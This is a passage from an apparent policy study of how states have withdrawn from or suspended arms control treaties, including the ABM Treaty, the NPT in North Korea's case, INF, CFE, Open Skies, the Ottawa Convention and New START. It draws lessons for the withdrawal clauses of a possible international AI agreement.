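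On 14 June 2002, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, the Russian foreign ministry announced that it no longer considered itself bound to refrain from acts that would defeat START II's purpose. Because START II had never entered into force, Russia had nothing to withdraw from and did not use its exit ground. Russia had made the treaty's entry into force depend on the preservation of the ABM Treaty and on several 1997 agreements that the United States had not ratified. Each government blamed the other for the failure. START II was already stalled when the American withdrawal ended it, and it is hard to know whether it would otherwise have survived. Dmitry Rogozin, who chaired the Duma's foreign affairs committee, had said in December 2001 that Russia would keep its heavy missiles and load them with multiple warheads.

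Bush and Putin still agreed to cut strategic warheads. On 24 May 2002, three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended, they signed a short treaty limiting each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. Either party could leave on three months' notice, without claiming that extraordinary events had threatened its supreme interests or giving any other reason. The Bush administration wanted flexibility throughout the new treaty, so the change may not reflect a judgment about the older clause. But the two governments had just been through a withdrawal, and they apparently saw little value in keeping the older clause's conditions.

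### From notice to interceptors

Construction of interceptor silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, began in June 2002, within days of the treaty's end. Bush ordered a first deployment that December, and the first interceptor went into its silo in July 2004. Breakout time is how long a state would need, once free of a treaty's limits, to build what the treaty had prevented. For the United States it was about two years, or about two and a half counted from the notice of withdrawal. Russia therefore had much longer than the six-month notice period to respond, and by Putin's account it could already get through missile defenses.

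The United States left the ABM Treaty when it had both a reason to want missile defences and a prospect of building them. The technology was not new, since the country had built interceptors in the 1970s and given them up. The administration now believed it could build a limited defence against a small number of missiles, although Christol described the tests up to the end of 2001 as "far from conclusive". That prospect was enough to make the treaty's limits seem intolerable, though they had been little burden for decades.

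Dormant obligations in an AI agreement would take effect only at the milestone, when at least one party could probably build the restricted systems and might have the most to gain from doing so. The parties would not have had decades of easy compliance before then.

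## North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1993 to 2003

North Korea announced twice that it was leaving the NPT, on 12 March 1993 and 10 January 2003. It suspended the first notice one day before it was due to take effect, and in 2003 it claimed that only that one day of notice remained. Other governments have never agreed on whether it left. Ahlström points out in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties* that North Korea, unlike the United States when it left the ABM Treaty, had already violated the treaty it was leaving.

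### Inspectors and the first notice

North Korea joined the treaty on 12 December 1985. Eleven days after the second announcement, its state news agency, KCNA (2003), said it had joined because the Soviet Union would not otherwise supply it with nuclear power stations. Members without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement within 18 months, which lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material and check that none of it goes into weapons. North Korea took more than six years. KCNA blamed the delay on American nuclear weapons in South Korea and on Team Spirit, a joint exercise by American and South Korean forces. The United States removed the weapons in 1991, and the two allies called off the exercise in January 1992. North Korea signed the agreement later that month.

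On 4 May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first report on its nuclear material. Inspectors visited six times over the next nine months and concluded that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, than it had reported. They asked to examine two sites that seemed to hold waste from the separation. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military. In February 1993 the IAEA's governing board backed the inspectors and called for a special inspection. The safeguards agreement allowed such inspections, but the agency had never used that power, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT*.

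North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993, using the treaty's own terms, "extraordinary events" and "supreme interests" (Peace Depot, 2024). It cited the allies' resumption of Team Spirit that year and the demand for a special inspection, which it said rested on intelligence that the United States had fabricated. *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (Du Preez and Potter, 2003) twice dates this notice to 1994, but its chronology correctly gives March 1993.

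The exercise was a weak ground for withdrawal, since the allies had held it many times before. Bunn and Timerbaev also reject the complaint that the inspectors were biased, because they think any bias was unrelated to the treaty's subject. Their reasoning is hard to accept, since the NPT itself requires the inspections. North Korea also argued that the inspections put it in danger. KCNA wrote that IAEA officials had passed inspection results to Washington, and that a divided country could not open its military bases to its enemy. A government in that position might sincerely believe that the inspections endangered it.

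A better objection is that North Korea had caused the special inspection by submitting an incomplete report, and had accepted the inspection procedure less than a year earlier. The second ground is more relevant to an AI agreement because North Korea treated the enforcement of one of its own treaty duties as an extraordinary event.

Nobody ruled on whether North Korea could withdraw for the reasons it gave. On 1 April 1993 the treaty's three depositary governments, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint statement, which their ambassadors circulated the next day (Batsanov, Weston and Ledogar (1993), in *Letter dated 2 April 1993 addressed to the Secretary-General*). They questioned whether the stated reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject, and noted that they had given North Korea assurances about nuclear weapons. They urged it to retract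 its announcement but did not call the notice invalid.

The IAEA referred the dispute to the Security Council in April. According to Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal*, a majority of the Council, including four of the five permanent members, appeared ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no nuclear weapons. China would not agree. In Resolution 825, adopted on 11 May, the Council only called on North Korea to reconsider and to allow inspections, and North Korea refused.

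Direct talks with the United States had more effect. On 11 June, one day before the notice was due to take effect, the two governments issued a joint statement in which North Korea said it had unilaterally decided to suspend its withdrawal for as long as it thought necessary. *Reprieve but not a pardon*, an article in Arms Control Today, welcomed this as a way to gain time for bringing North Korea into full compliance. Few people seem to have worried then about whether the 91 days of notice that had already passed would still count if North Korea resumed its withdrawal.

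### Nine years of suspension

In a statement circulated by the United Nations (1994), North Korea claimed that suspending its withdrawal from the treaty gave it a "special status" that freed it from routine inspections. KCNA later argued that because the safeguards agreement depended on the treaty, suspending the withdrawal had suspended the agreement too. Inspectors could replace the tapes and batteries in their monitoring equipment, but they could not carry out full inspections.

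This reasoning is backwards, because if the withdrawal had not taken effect, North Korea was still a party with all of a party's obligations. It was claiming a unique status that let it keep its membership while escaping inspection. KCNA quotes an American official, Thomas Hubbard, and the head of the IAEA, Hans Blix, as acknowledging this status. Even if the quotations are accurate, both men were dealing with a government that controlled the inspectors' access, and they may have been describing what it would allow. The IAEA's board took the opposite view and found that North Korea's non-compliance was growing.

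In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its small reactor at Yongbyon without inspectors present. The IAEA had said that it needed to be there to work out how much plutonium the reactor had produced in earlier years. The United States considered an attack. On 13 June North Korea left the IAEA, which ended neither its NPT membership nor its safeguards agreement, as Kirgis explained in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2003). Former president Jimmy Carter then visited Pyongyang and helped to calm the crisis. (Bunn and Timerbaev place his visit in 1993 and credit it with the suspension of the notice, but he went a year later.)

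The result was the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring. The United States promised to organize the construction of two power reactors less suited to making bomb material, and to supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was finished. North Korea would accept full inspections only after receiving a significant part of the new reactors. According to du Preez and Potter, it also agreed to remain a party to the NPT, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was still one day from leaving.

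The freeze held for eight years, and North Korea produced no plutonium in that time. The reactors, which the United States had agreed to provide by 2003, fell far behind schedule. KCNA complained that the supply contract came almost eight months late, that work on the site did not start until August 1997, and that workers poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002. The delay also hurt the United States, because it postponed the full inspections.

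The arrangement collapsed in three months. Kerr, in *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*, gives the sequence:

- In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea about a secret programme to enrich uranium, another way to make bomb material. They reported that North Korea had admitted it, which North Korea later denied.
- On 14 November the consortium building the reactors suspended the oil deliveries.
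- On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart its frozen facilities.
- Between 22 and 24 December it cut the IAEA's seals and disrupted its surveillance equipment.
- On 27 December it ordered the inspectors out, and they left on 31 December.

North Korea probably expelled the inspectors before it announced its withdrawal in 2003. Kerr gives this order, using dates from the IAEA, although du Preez and Potter, and also Bunn and Rhinelander, put the expulsion after the announcement. On Kerr's dates, North Korea expelled the inspectors while its 1993 withdrawal was still suspended, even by its own account.

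### The one-day argument

On 10 January 2003 North Korea declared an "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal, in a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*. The exit would take effect the next day, a Saturday, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003). The argument for such short notice runs as follows:

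1. The NPT requires three months' notice, so the notice of 12 March 1993 would have taken effect on 12 June 1993.
2. On 11 June 1993 North Korea suspended the effect of its withdrawal, but it did not cancel the notice.
3. The time that had already passed continued to count, and North Korea alone could decide how long the suspension lasted.
4. When North Korea ended the suspension on 10 January 2003, one day of the notice period remained.

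The dates are undisputed, but it is harder to support the claim that a party can suspend its notice of withdrawal and later count the days that had already passed. Article X of the NPT does not mention suspending a notice. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a party revoke a notice before it takes effect, but does not mention suspending or resuming one.

North Korea's best argument is that a party with the right to cancel a notice of withdrawal should also have the right to suspend it, which is a milder step. The United States had agreed to a statement that referred to suspension, and other governments welcomed it. If they had insisted in June 1993 that North Korea either cancel the notice or let it take effect, North Korea might have chosen to withdraw.

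The counterargument is that the notice period exists to protect the states that remain, by giving them and the Security Council three months to respond before a member leaves. They lose that protection if a state can revive an old notice on any day it chooses. They had 91 days in 1993, but in 2003 they had one day to respond to a reactor about to restart, a suspected uranium programme and the absence of inspectors. North Korea and the United States could hardly waive the notice period for all the other parties in a joint statement. On this view, North Korea revoked its notice in 1993, whatever word it used, and needed a new one to leave. This seems the better reading, and North Korea's 1994 promise to remain a party supports it.

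Bunn and Timerbaev find a further problem in the reasons. If North Korea was completing its 1993 notice, then it was relying on the reasons it gave in 1993, which were a military exercise ten years in the past and an inspection demand that the Agreed Framework had since put off. In its letter of January 2003 it complained about other things, chiefly President Bush's description of it as part of an "axis of evil" and the American policy of pre-emptive attack. Those complaints belonged to a new notice, which would have needed a new three months. (Bunn and Rhinelander write that North Korea apparently gave no reasons at all in 2003, but du Preez and Potter quote the letter.)

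The newer complaints were arguably stronger. A leaked American nuclear policy review from January 2002 listed North Korea among the countries the United States should be ready to use nuclear weapons against, and the Agreed Framework had promised assurances against that. Bunn and Timerbaev think the 2003 claim was inadequate too. Still, a threat of nuclear attack is much closer to the subject of the NPT than a routine exercise, and North Korea could have made a respectable case from it if it had waited three months.

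Two weeks after the announcement, Kirgis wrote that the short notice might not invalidate the exit. Article X requires three months' notice but does not make it a condition of leaving. On this reading, North Korea broke a promise, and any state that could show harm from the short notice could in theory claim reparation. Kirgis also considered whether the exit would take effect only after three months, and found even that uncertain. His reading that notice is not a condition fits the treaty's wording, but it would leave the notice period with very little force, because the harm would be hard to prove and no court was likely to hear the claim.

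### After April 2003

Most governments treated the January announcement as a new notice of withdrawal. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said the same day that a withdrawal could take effect only after three months. By early April, du Preez and Potter reported a "generally held view" that North Korea would be out of the treaty on 10 April, although the depositaries had issued no statement saying so.

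On this view, North Korea still had its treaty duties until 10 April, including the duty to accept inspections. Carlson (2003) explains in *The crisis in North Korea* that the IAEA's board relied on this when it reported North Korea to the Security Council on 12 February for violating those duties. If the one-day argument had been sound, North Korea would no longer have been a party to the treaty by then, though its earlier breaches would still have counted.

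Even after three months, Japan did not accept that North Korea's exit was complete. VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003) reported that on 11 April Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Yasuo Fukuda, said Japan had received no official notification and still considered North Korea a party. He added that there seemed to be no international consensus that it had left. Du Preez and Potter cite a letter of 10 January addressed to the Security Council's president and the treaty's parties, so Japan's complaint may have been about the letter's delivery. It may also have been about the content, since a letter ending the suspension of an earlier withdrawal is not quite the same as three months' notice of a new one. More recently, Just Security's *How International Law Could Help Preserve Nonproliferation in East Asia* called the exit legally questionable because of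 the missing notice.

The passage of time probably cured this defect. The three-month notice period exists to give warning, and by April 2003 every party had had that warning. A rule that a faulty notice can never take effect, however long everyone has known about it, would protect nobody. Bunn and Timerbaev reject the one-day argument but note that far more than three months have passed, and they turn to whether North Korea's reasons were good enough. An objection to the reasons does not weaken with time, but it is harder to enforce than an objection to the notice because the treaty leaves the decision to the withdrawing state.

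### Leaving while in breach

Article X does not require a withdrawing party to have complied with the treaty, and North Korea had not. Ford notes in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that each of North Korea's withdrawal announcements followed the exposure of secret nuclear work, on plutonium before the 1993 announcement and on uranium enrichment before the one in 2003. The White House press secretary, Ari Fleischer, said in January 2003 that the "real news" was North Korea's admission that it was violating the treaty, and that its withdrawal was secondary.

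An old legal principle holds that nobody should profit from his own wrong, and one can argue from it that a state that violates a treaty loses the right to withdraw until it has remedied the violation. Germany proposed in 2004 that the NPT parties agree on such a rule, and Bunn and Rhinelander supported the idea. But Germany would not have needed to propose the rule if it had already been clear. The rule would also require somebody to establish the breach. In North Korea's case, the IAEA's board had found violations of the safeguards agreement, but no international organization has officially reported a breach of Article II, the promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Acceptance and Compliance with Nuclear Non-Proliferation Obligations*, North Korea would have broken that promise if its withdrawal was invalid or if it acquired a weapon before it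 withdrew.

As the treaty stands, a state in breach can probably leave, but it remains legally responsible for what it did as a member. That responsibility matters legally, but it gives the other parties little leverage over a government that already has the material it wants. Joyner (2012) places North Korea on the same legal footing as India, Israel and Pakistan, whose nuclear programmes other states have no substantive legal grounds to challenge. Du Preez and Potter had earlier seen an important difference between North Korea and at least India and Pakistan, which never promised to remain without nuclear weapons. North Korea made that promise and pursued the weapons while still bound by it.

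### Why the inspections lapsed

Under Article 26 of North Korea's safeguards agreement, which provides for inspections, the agreement remains in force as long as North Korea is a party to the NPT. Kirgis concluded that a valid withdrawal from the treaty would therefore end the safeguards agreement at the same time, and North Korea drew the same conclusion in its statement of 10 January.

The drafters tied safeguards to treaty membership because the inspections were meant to check compliance with the treaty. But a state still has its plutonium after it leaves. North Korea had produced the spent fuel at Yongbyon while it was a party to the NPT, and the IAEA had monitored that fuel since 1994. Once the treaty no longer applied, nothing in the safeguards agreement required North Korea to keep the fuel out of weapons or allow anyone to inspect it. Several governments later proposed that safeguards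 continue after a state withdraws.

Peh and Park argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that inspections exposed North Korea's violations and gave other states a legitimate basis for responding, even though the inspections could not prevent its withdrawal. This is a fair defense of the treaty's record, because without the 1992 inspections other governments would have had far less evidence of undeclared plutonium. But the inspections also led North Korea to give notice of withdrawal, and it was able to end them by leaving the treaty.

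### How others responded

The Security Council met on 9 April 2003, the day before North Korea's withdrawal was due to take effect by the usual count. China and Russia had objected to the Council's involvement, and on 8 April China blocked a statement criticizing North Korea. The United States had helped put the matter on the agenda but did not press for action. The Council was badly divided over the war in Iraq, and North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. After a closed meeting, the Council's president told reporters that the members were concerned and would follow developments. The Council had received three months' warning, as the treaty's drafters intended, but took almost no action.

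The NPT parties chose not to decide whether North Korea was still one of them. North Korea did not attend their 2005 review conference, and the chair kept North Korea's nameplate aside. The International Peace Institute gives several reasons for not deciding. If North Korea came back, the parties would find it convenient never to have recognized a withdrawal that others might copy. Recognizing the withdrawal would also force them either to accept that a state may build up a weapons programme and leave, or to punish a state for using a right that the treaty gives it. It would also create a new category of nuclear-armed state that had acquired its weapons through the NPT.

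Leaving the question open also gave North Korea something to offer in negotiations. In September 2005, in talks with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, it agreed to abandon its nuclear weapons and return to the treaty. That agreement soon broke down, and North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006.

In Resolution 1718, adopted on 14 October 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea and demanded that it retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the NPT. The demand to retract implies that North Korea's withdrawal was incomplete, while the demand to return implies that it had already left. The Council did not need to settle which was true, because it also used its own powers under the UN Charter to order North Korea to act in accordance with the obligations of NPT parties, so that those obligations would apply whether or not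 it was still a member. North Korea has refused to comply.

North Korea's formal status under the NPT remains unsettled. In 2010, UN documents still listed it among the parties, with a note that its membership was uncertain. Ford, a former American official, treats the withdrawal as complete since January 2003, as does North Korea. During the parties' 2026 review conference, North Korea again declared that the NPT does not bind it, according to New Kerala's *North Korea Declares Itself Not Bound by NPT, Rejects UN Pressure*.

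### An exit kept in reserve

The first lesson is that a state allowed to suspend its notice and resume it later can use up most of the notice period when little is at stake, then leave almost at once when it matters. The legal argument for this is weak, but North Korea acted on it, and Ahlström observed in 2004 that neither North Korea nor the United States had suffered any negative consequences for their treaty withdrawals. In an AI agreement, a party could give notice years before AI reached the milestone, suspend it on the last day, and revive it when its duties were about to begin. The other parties might even welcome the suspension, as happened in 1993.

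The second lesson is that a state can prepare inside a treaty and leave when it is ready. Membership mainly gave North Korea more than six years without full inspections. It gained less technology than one might expect. The Soviet power stations never got past a site survey, the Yongbyon reactor followed a published British design, and the uranium probably came mostly from North Korea's own mines. The notice period covered only the last part of this long preparation. By the time North Korea left, American intelligence believed that it had already made one or two weapons, and it had spent fuel with enough plutonium for several more. It claimed to have nuclear weapons in February 2005 and tested one 20 months later.

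North Korea had to hide some of its preparation because the NPT's limits already applied to it. Under an AI agreement whose obligations stay dormant until AI reaches a specified milestone, a party could openly build up its computing capacity and research staff until that point, then withdraw without having broken any rule.

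## Withdrawals from other arms treaties since 2019

Since 2019 the United States, Russia and five other European states have left a total of four arms treaties. Two of the treaties had a supreme-interests clause. The other two let a party leave without claiming that anything extraordinary had happened, so comparing the two pairs gives a rough idea of what that requirement changes. A fifth treaty, New START, also had the clause, but Russia suspended its participation instead of withdrawing.

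| Treaty and year of signature | Condition for leaving | Reasons required? | Notice period | Who left, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces, 1987 | Extraordinary events | Yes | Six months | United States, August 2019 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, 1990 | Extraordinary events, or a build-up by another party | Yes | 150 days | Russia, November 2023 |
| Open Skies, 1992 | None | No | Six months | United States, November 2020; Russia, December 2021 |
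| Landmine convention, 1997 | None | Yes | Six months, longer during an armed conflict | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, December 2025; Finland, January 2026; Poland, February 2026 |
| New START, 2010 | Extraordinary events | Yes | Three months | Nobody; it expired in February 2026 |

### The INF Treaty and the 9M729

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Article XV, in the text published by the Reagan Library (1987), is a standard supreme-interests clause that requires six months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind the withdrawal. The treaty also set up a Special Verification Commission, which had to meet if either party wanted to resolve a compliance question.

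From 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied it and put the missile's range at 480 kilometres, just under the limit. The commission met in 2016 and 2017 but did not resolve the dispute. On 20 October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. Russian non-compliance was a key reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, more than three months after the announcement.

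Secretary of State Mike Pompeo used the clause's own words when he said that Russia's continued violation had given rise to extraordinary events that jeopardized American supreme interests. He also said that the United States would not stay bound by limits that Russia was openly breaking. *Going, Going, Gone?* (Evans 2021) quotes this statement in a comparison of several uses of the clause. Of all the withdrawals under such clauses, this one is closest to the leading example of an extraordinary event that American officials gave in the 1960s, which was a violation by another party.

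The United States could probably have ended the INF Treaty for material breach under general treaty law, since the treaty in effect bound only two sides. But the dispute would then have been about whether Russia had committed the breach. Under Article XV, the United States had only to decide that Russia had, and that the violation endangered U.S. supreme interests. Pompeo also mentioned material breach. The United States suspended its obligations on the day it gave notice, and Russia suspended its own the same day. For the next six months, both governments were formally in the treaty but neither accepted that it had to observe it, so the notice period gave little protection to either.

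Russia said that the United States had long wanted to destroy the treaty in order to remove restrictions on its missiles. China also suspected that Washington was seeking a military advantage. The United Kingdom and NATO's secretary general accepted the American account. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, and less than three weeks later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile against a target more than 500 kilometres away. Russia took the speed of the test as evidence of bad faith and of earlier violations. It is weak evidence of a violation, because the treaty banned production and flight tests but allowed research. It is better evidence that the Americans wanted the weapon as well as objecting to the Russian one. Both governments had also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles. (Evans writes that their concern was China's intercontinental missiles,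 but the INF Treaty did not limit anyone's.)

Evans concludes that no state has challenged a withdrawing party's right to judge for itself whether extraordinary events exist. That holds for the INF case, where Russia and China disputed the facts and the motives but never claimed that the United States lacked the right to decide. It fits North Korea less well, since three governments questioned in 1993 whether its reasons were extraordinary events at all, as Evans also reports.

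### Two exits in one article

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) set equal limits for NATO and the Warsaw Pact on five kinds of equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals. Rosa Hernández reported in *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty* (2023) that members destroyed more than 72,000 pieces of equipment under the treaty.

Article XIX, as published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gives a party two grounds for withdrawing. The second paragraph is the usual supreme-interests clause, which requires 150 days' notice and a statement of events. The third paragraph lets a party withdraw if another party increases its holdings of tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft or attack helicopters "in such proportions as to pose an obvious threat to the balance of forces" in the treaty area.

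This treaty paragraph applies only to holdings "outside the scope of the limitations of this Treaty". It covers a build-up that the treaty permits, presumably including equipment kept east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. A party that exceeded its limits would be in breach, and the others already had remedies for that. The drafters were therefore willing to let a state leave over another member's lawful conduct, if it was of a stated kind and on a large scale.

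The named ground also omits the words "if it decides", so a party relying on it would have more to prove, since other governments can count tanks and dispute whether a threat is obvious. But the paragraph grants this right "in particular", which presents the build-up as one example of the general right to withdraw. A state that cannot show an obvious threat can still withdraw under the second paragraph, relying on its own judgement. A named ground can restrict withdrawal only if it replaces the general clause, and the drafters kept both.

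### Russia leaves the CFE Treaty, 2023

Russia used the general clause. Materials for the upper house of its parliament cited it as the legal basis for leaving, as Interfax's *Russia's Federation Council approves withdrawal from CFE Treaty* (2023) reported. The diplomatic note of 9 June 2023 named no paragraph of Article XIX but followed the wording of the second. It is attached to a speech by Russia's chief delegate to arms control talks in Vienna, Gavrilov (2023), in *Statement by Mr. Konstantin Gavrilov*. (The official translation of the speech has "exceptional circumstances" where Russia's own English version of the note has "extraordinary events". The Russian phrase still says "circumstances", as it did when the negotiators of 1963 changed only the English.)

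The note gave three main reasons:

- New states had joined NATO without any matching change in the CFE Treaty's two groups, and older NATO members had stationed equipment on their territory. Russia said that NATO had thereby repeatedly evaded or exceeded its group limits.
- NATO members had not kept a political commitment made in Istanbul in 1999 to ratify an updated version of the treaty quickly.
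- Some parties had acted against the treaty's objectives, particularly by transferring conventional arms.

It then described Finland's accession to NATO, the prospect of other countries' forces in Finland, and Sweden's pending membership as the "last straw". The named ground would have fit these complaints poorly, because Finland and Sweden were not parties to the treaty and the paragraph refers only to a build-up by "another State Party".

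Most of Russia's complaints were old. The updated treaty was meant to deal with the end of the Warsaw Pact, but only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine ratified it. NATO governments refused to ratify it while Russian forces remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia had a fair point that the original treaty had become strange. Konstantin Kosachyov, a deputy speaker of Russia's upper house, noted that it still counted the armies of Romania and Bulgaria on Russia's side, though both countries had joined NATO. But Russia had lived with that situation for nearly two decades, so it needed a more recent event to cite in its notice, and used Finland and Sweden's moves to join NATO.

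Russia's recent complaint combined an event that had happened, Finland's accession to NATO, with an American deployment that had not. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov told parliament that the accession created a "real prospect" of American troops on Russia's border, according to OSW's *A futile gesture* (2023). The withdrawal clause refers to events that "have jeopardized" a state's interests, and states had failed in the 1960s to get wording about likely dangers into the NPT. A senior American official called the arguments about Finland, Sweden and Ukraine "not credible", but nobody treated the withdrawal as void.

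The treaty required a conference within 21 days of the notice. *After withdrawal, what?* (Dunay 2023) dates it to 29 June, one day before the deadline. At the conference, Ryabkov told the other parties that Russia would leave no matter what and advised them not to waste time on "useless appeals" (TASS 2023). Russia left on 7 November.

NATO members responded by suspending the treaty because, according to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023), they could not accept a situation in which they complied and Russia did not. The Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs on the suspension of operation* (2023) also cited Russia's long non-compliance and its attack on Ukraine. Belarus, which had stayed in the treaty when Russia left, later suspended it too. It relied on the Vienna Convention's article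 on breach, according to the depositary's record, the Government of the Netherlands' *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. As a result of Russia's withdrawal, most of the remaining members were still in the treaty but no longer applied it.

### Open Skies, with no condition

The Treaty on Open Skies lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. In the text kept by the Government of Canada, a depositary, Article XV lets any party withdraw on six months' notice. It does not mention extraordinary events or require the party to give reasons. The depositaries must call a conference 30 to 60 days after the notice to consider how the withdrawal affects the treaty, but the conference's agenda does not include whether the departing state has good grounds.

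The United States gave notice of its withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty on 22 May 2020. The treaty did not require it to give reasons, but Pompeo said the decision was a response to Russian violations, according to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020). American complaints included Russian restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Pompeo added that the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance, according to a statement quoted by the European Leadership Network (2020). The conference of states parties met in July, and the United States left in November as planned.

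The US withdrawal made the treaty less favorable to Russia. Under the first allocation of flights, Russia and Belarus together could make four over the United States, and the United States could make eight over them. Now Russia could no longer fly over American territory, while America's allies could still photograph Russia. Only members can request copies of the images from any flight, but Russia suspected that the allies would pass them on to the United States. It asked for written guarantees that they would not, and was not satisfied with the response. Russia gave notice in June 2021. NATO members urged it to reconsider during the six-month notice period, but it left in December. Russia also explained its decision at length, although the withdrawal clause did not require an explanation.

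### The landmine convention and the wartime rule

Under Article 20 of the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines, a party may withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty", and no extraordinary event is necessary. It must notify the other parties, the depositary and the UN Security Council, and fully explain its reasons. The withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the state is engaged in an armed conflict at that point, it remains bound until the conflict ends.

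Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August. All five border Russia, which never joined the convention and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Their governments argued that the military threat had grown and that they needed every available means of defence. These reasons would have worked equally well under a supreme-interests clause. They concern a dangerous non-party with the prohibited weapon, much like the American worry about China in 1963. They are also more directly related to the convention's subject than NATO membership is to the number of tanks in Europe.

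None of the five was at war when its six-month notice period ended, so all of them left on time. The wartime rule may have encouraged them to withdraw early. A state that waits until it is attacked to give notice cannot leave until the fighting is over, so a government that fears an invasion and thinks it will want mines has to give notice at least six months beforehand.

Ukraine was already at war when its president approved a decision to withdraw from the Ottawa Convention on landmines in June 2025, so Article 20 would have kept the country bound until the war ended. In July Ukraine instead notified the other parties that it was suspending the convention. The convention has no provision for suspension, and several parties objected.

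### Suspension as an alternative to leaving

A state that suspends a treaty remains a party but stops performing some or all of its duties under it. The Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty permits it, if all the other parties consent, or on a few general grounds such as another party's material breach. North Korea did something different in 1993, when it suspended its notice of withdrawal from a treaty.

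Russia suspended its implementation of the CFE Treaty in 2007, sixteen years before leaving. The treaty contains no right to suspend, but Russia gave 150 days' notice, the period that Article XIX sets for withdrawal, apparently on the theory that a state entitled to leave may take a smaller step in the same way. But a state that leaves also gives up its rights, and Russia kept its seat in the consultative group until 2015. The United States stopped carrying out some of its obligations towards Russia only in 2011, so for about four years Russia received much of the benefit of a treaty that it was not applying. American officials maintained that the suspension had no valid legal basis.

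According to Gavrilov, Russia suspended the treaty rather than withdrawing so that it could still be revived. That may have been a sincere aim, but suspension also freed Russia from inspections and limits at once, leaving it little practical reason to withdraw. When Russia did withdraw in 2023, an American official told Rosa Hernández that the move changed "nothing on the ground".

The second Russian suspension concerned New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Article XIV lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that its supreme interests are in danger. On 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, which Russia blamed on American hostility over Ukraine, among other things. Russia ended inspections and data exchanges but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, which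 also restrained the United States. Because it was suspending its participation and not withdrawing, it didn't need to give three months' notice or claim that its supreme interests were in danger.

The United States called the suspension legally invalid. It then withheld data and notifications as countermeasures, and said that it too would respect the limits. New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the two governments had already used it. The treaty therefore could not run past 5 February 2026, and the suspension did not change that date. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired with no agreement in force to replace it.

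### With the condition and without it

Pompeo announced both American exits, from the INF Treaty in 2019 and from Open Skies in 2020. They are the closest comparison available because the same government withdrew both times, it accused Russia of a violation both times, and both treaties required six months' notice. In each case the United States said that Russian compliance might change the outcome, then left on the first possible day. The INF announcement included a statement about extraordinary events and supreme interests, which the Open Skies Treaty did not require. It is hard to find any other difference that this requirement made.

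Russia's two exits were less alike. It left Open Skies about a year after the United States did, but formally remained in the CFE Treaty for sixteen years after it stopped applying the treaty. The CFE Treaty's extraordinary-events condition may not explain that delay, because by its own account Russia had grounds for leaving long before 2023, and suspension already gave it most of what withdrawal would have. States did not rush to leave the treaties without such a condition either. Open Skies had been in force since 2002 when the first state left, and the five states that left the landmine treaty did so more than three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

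A list of withdrawals leaves out governments that considered leaving a treaty but decided they could not honestly claim an extraordinary event, so these cases cannot show how often the condition deterred withdrawal. The sample is also small, and the cases all come from a period of bad relations between Russia and the West, when nearly any European government could point to a serious threat. The condition might be harder to meet in calmer years.

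Among states that had decided to leave, the extraordinary-events condition affected what they wrote but had no visible effect on whether or when they left. A simple duty to give reasons, like the one in the landmine convention, could have produced much of the effect on what they wrote. Only the landmine convention's wartime rule kept a state bound after it had decided to leave. That rule depends on whether there is a war, not on the departing state's judgment. It bound Ukraine, which tried to avoid it by suspending the convention.

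## Iran's threat to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In early December 2026, Iran was still a party to the NPT and had not given notice of withdrawal. But its lawmakers had drafted bills to leave the treaty, and its officials had said the decision depended on how the United States behaved. Iran's case for leaving would rest on attacks on its nuclear sites, which are much more closely related to the treaty's subject than the military exercise North Korea cited in 1993.

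### From the first attacks to the November statements

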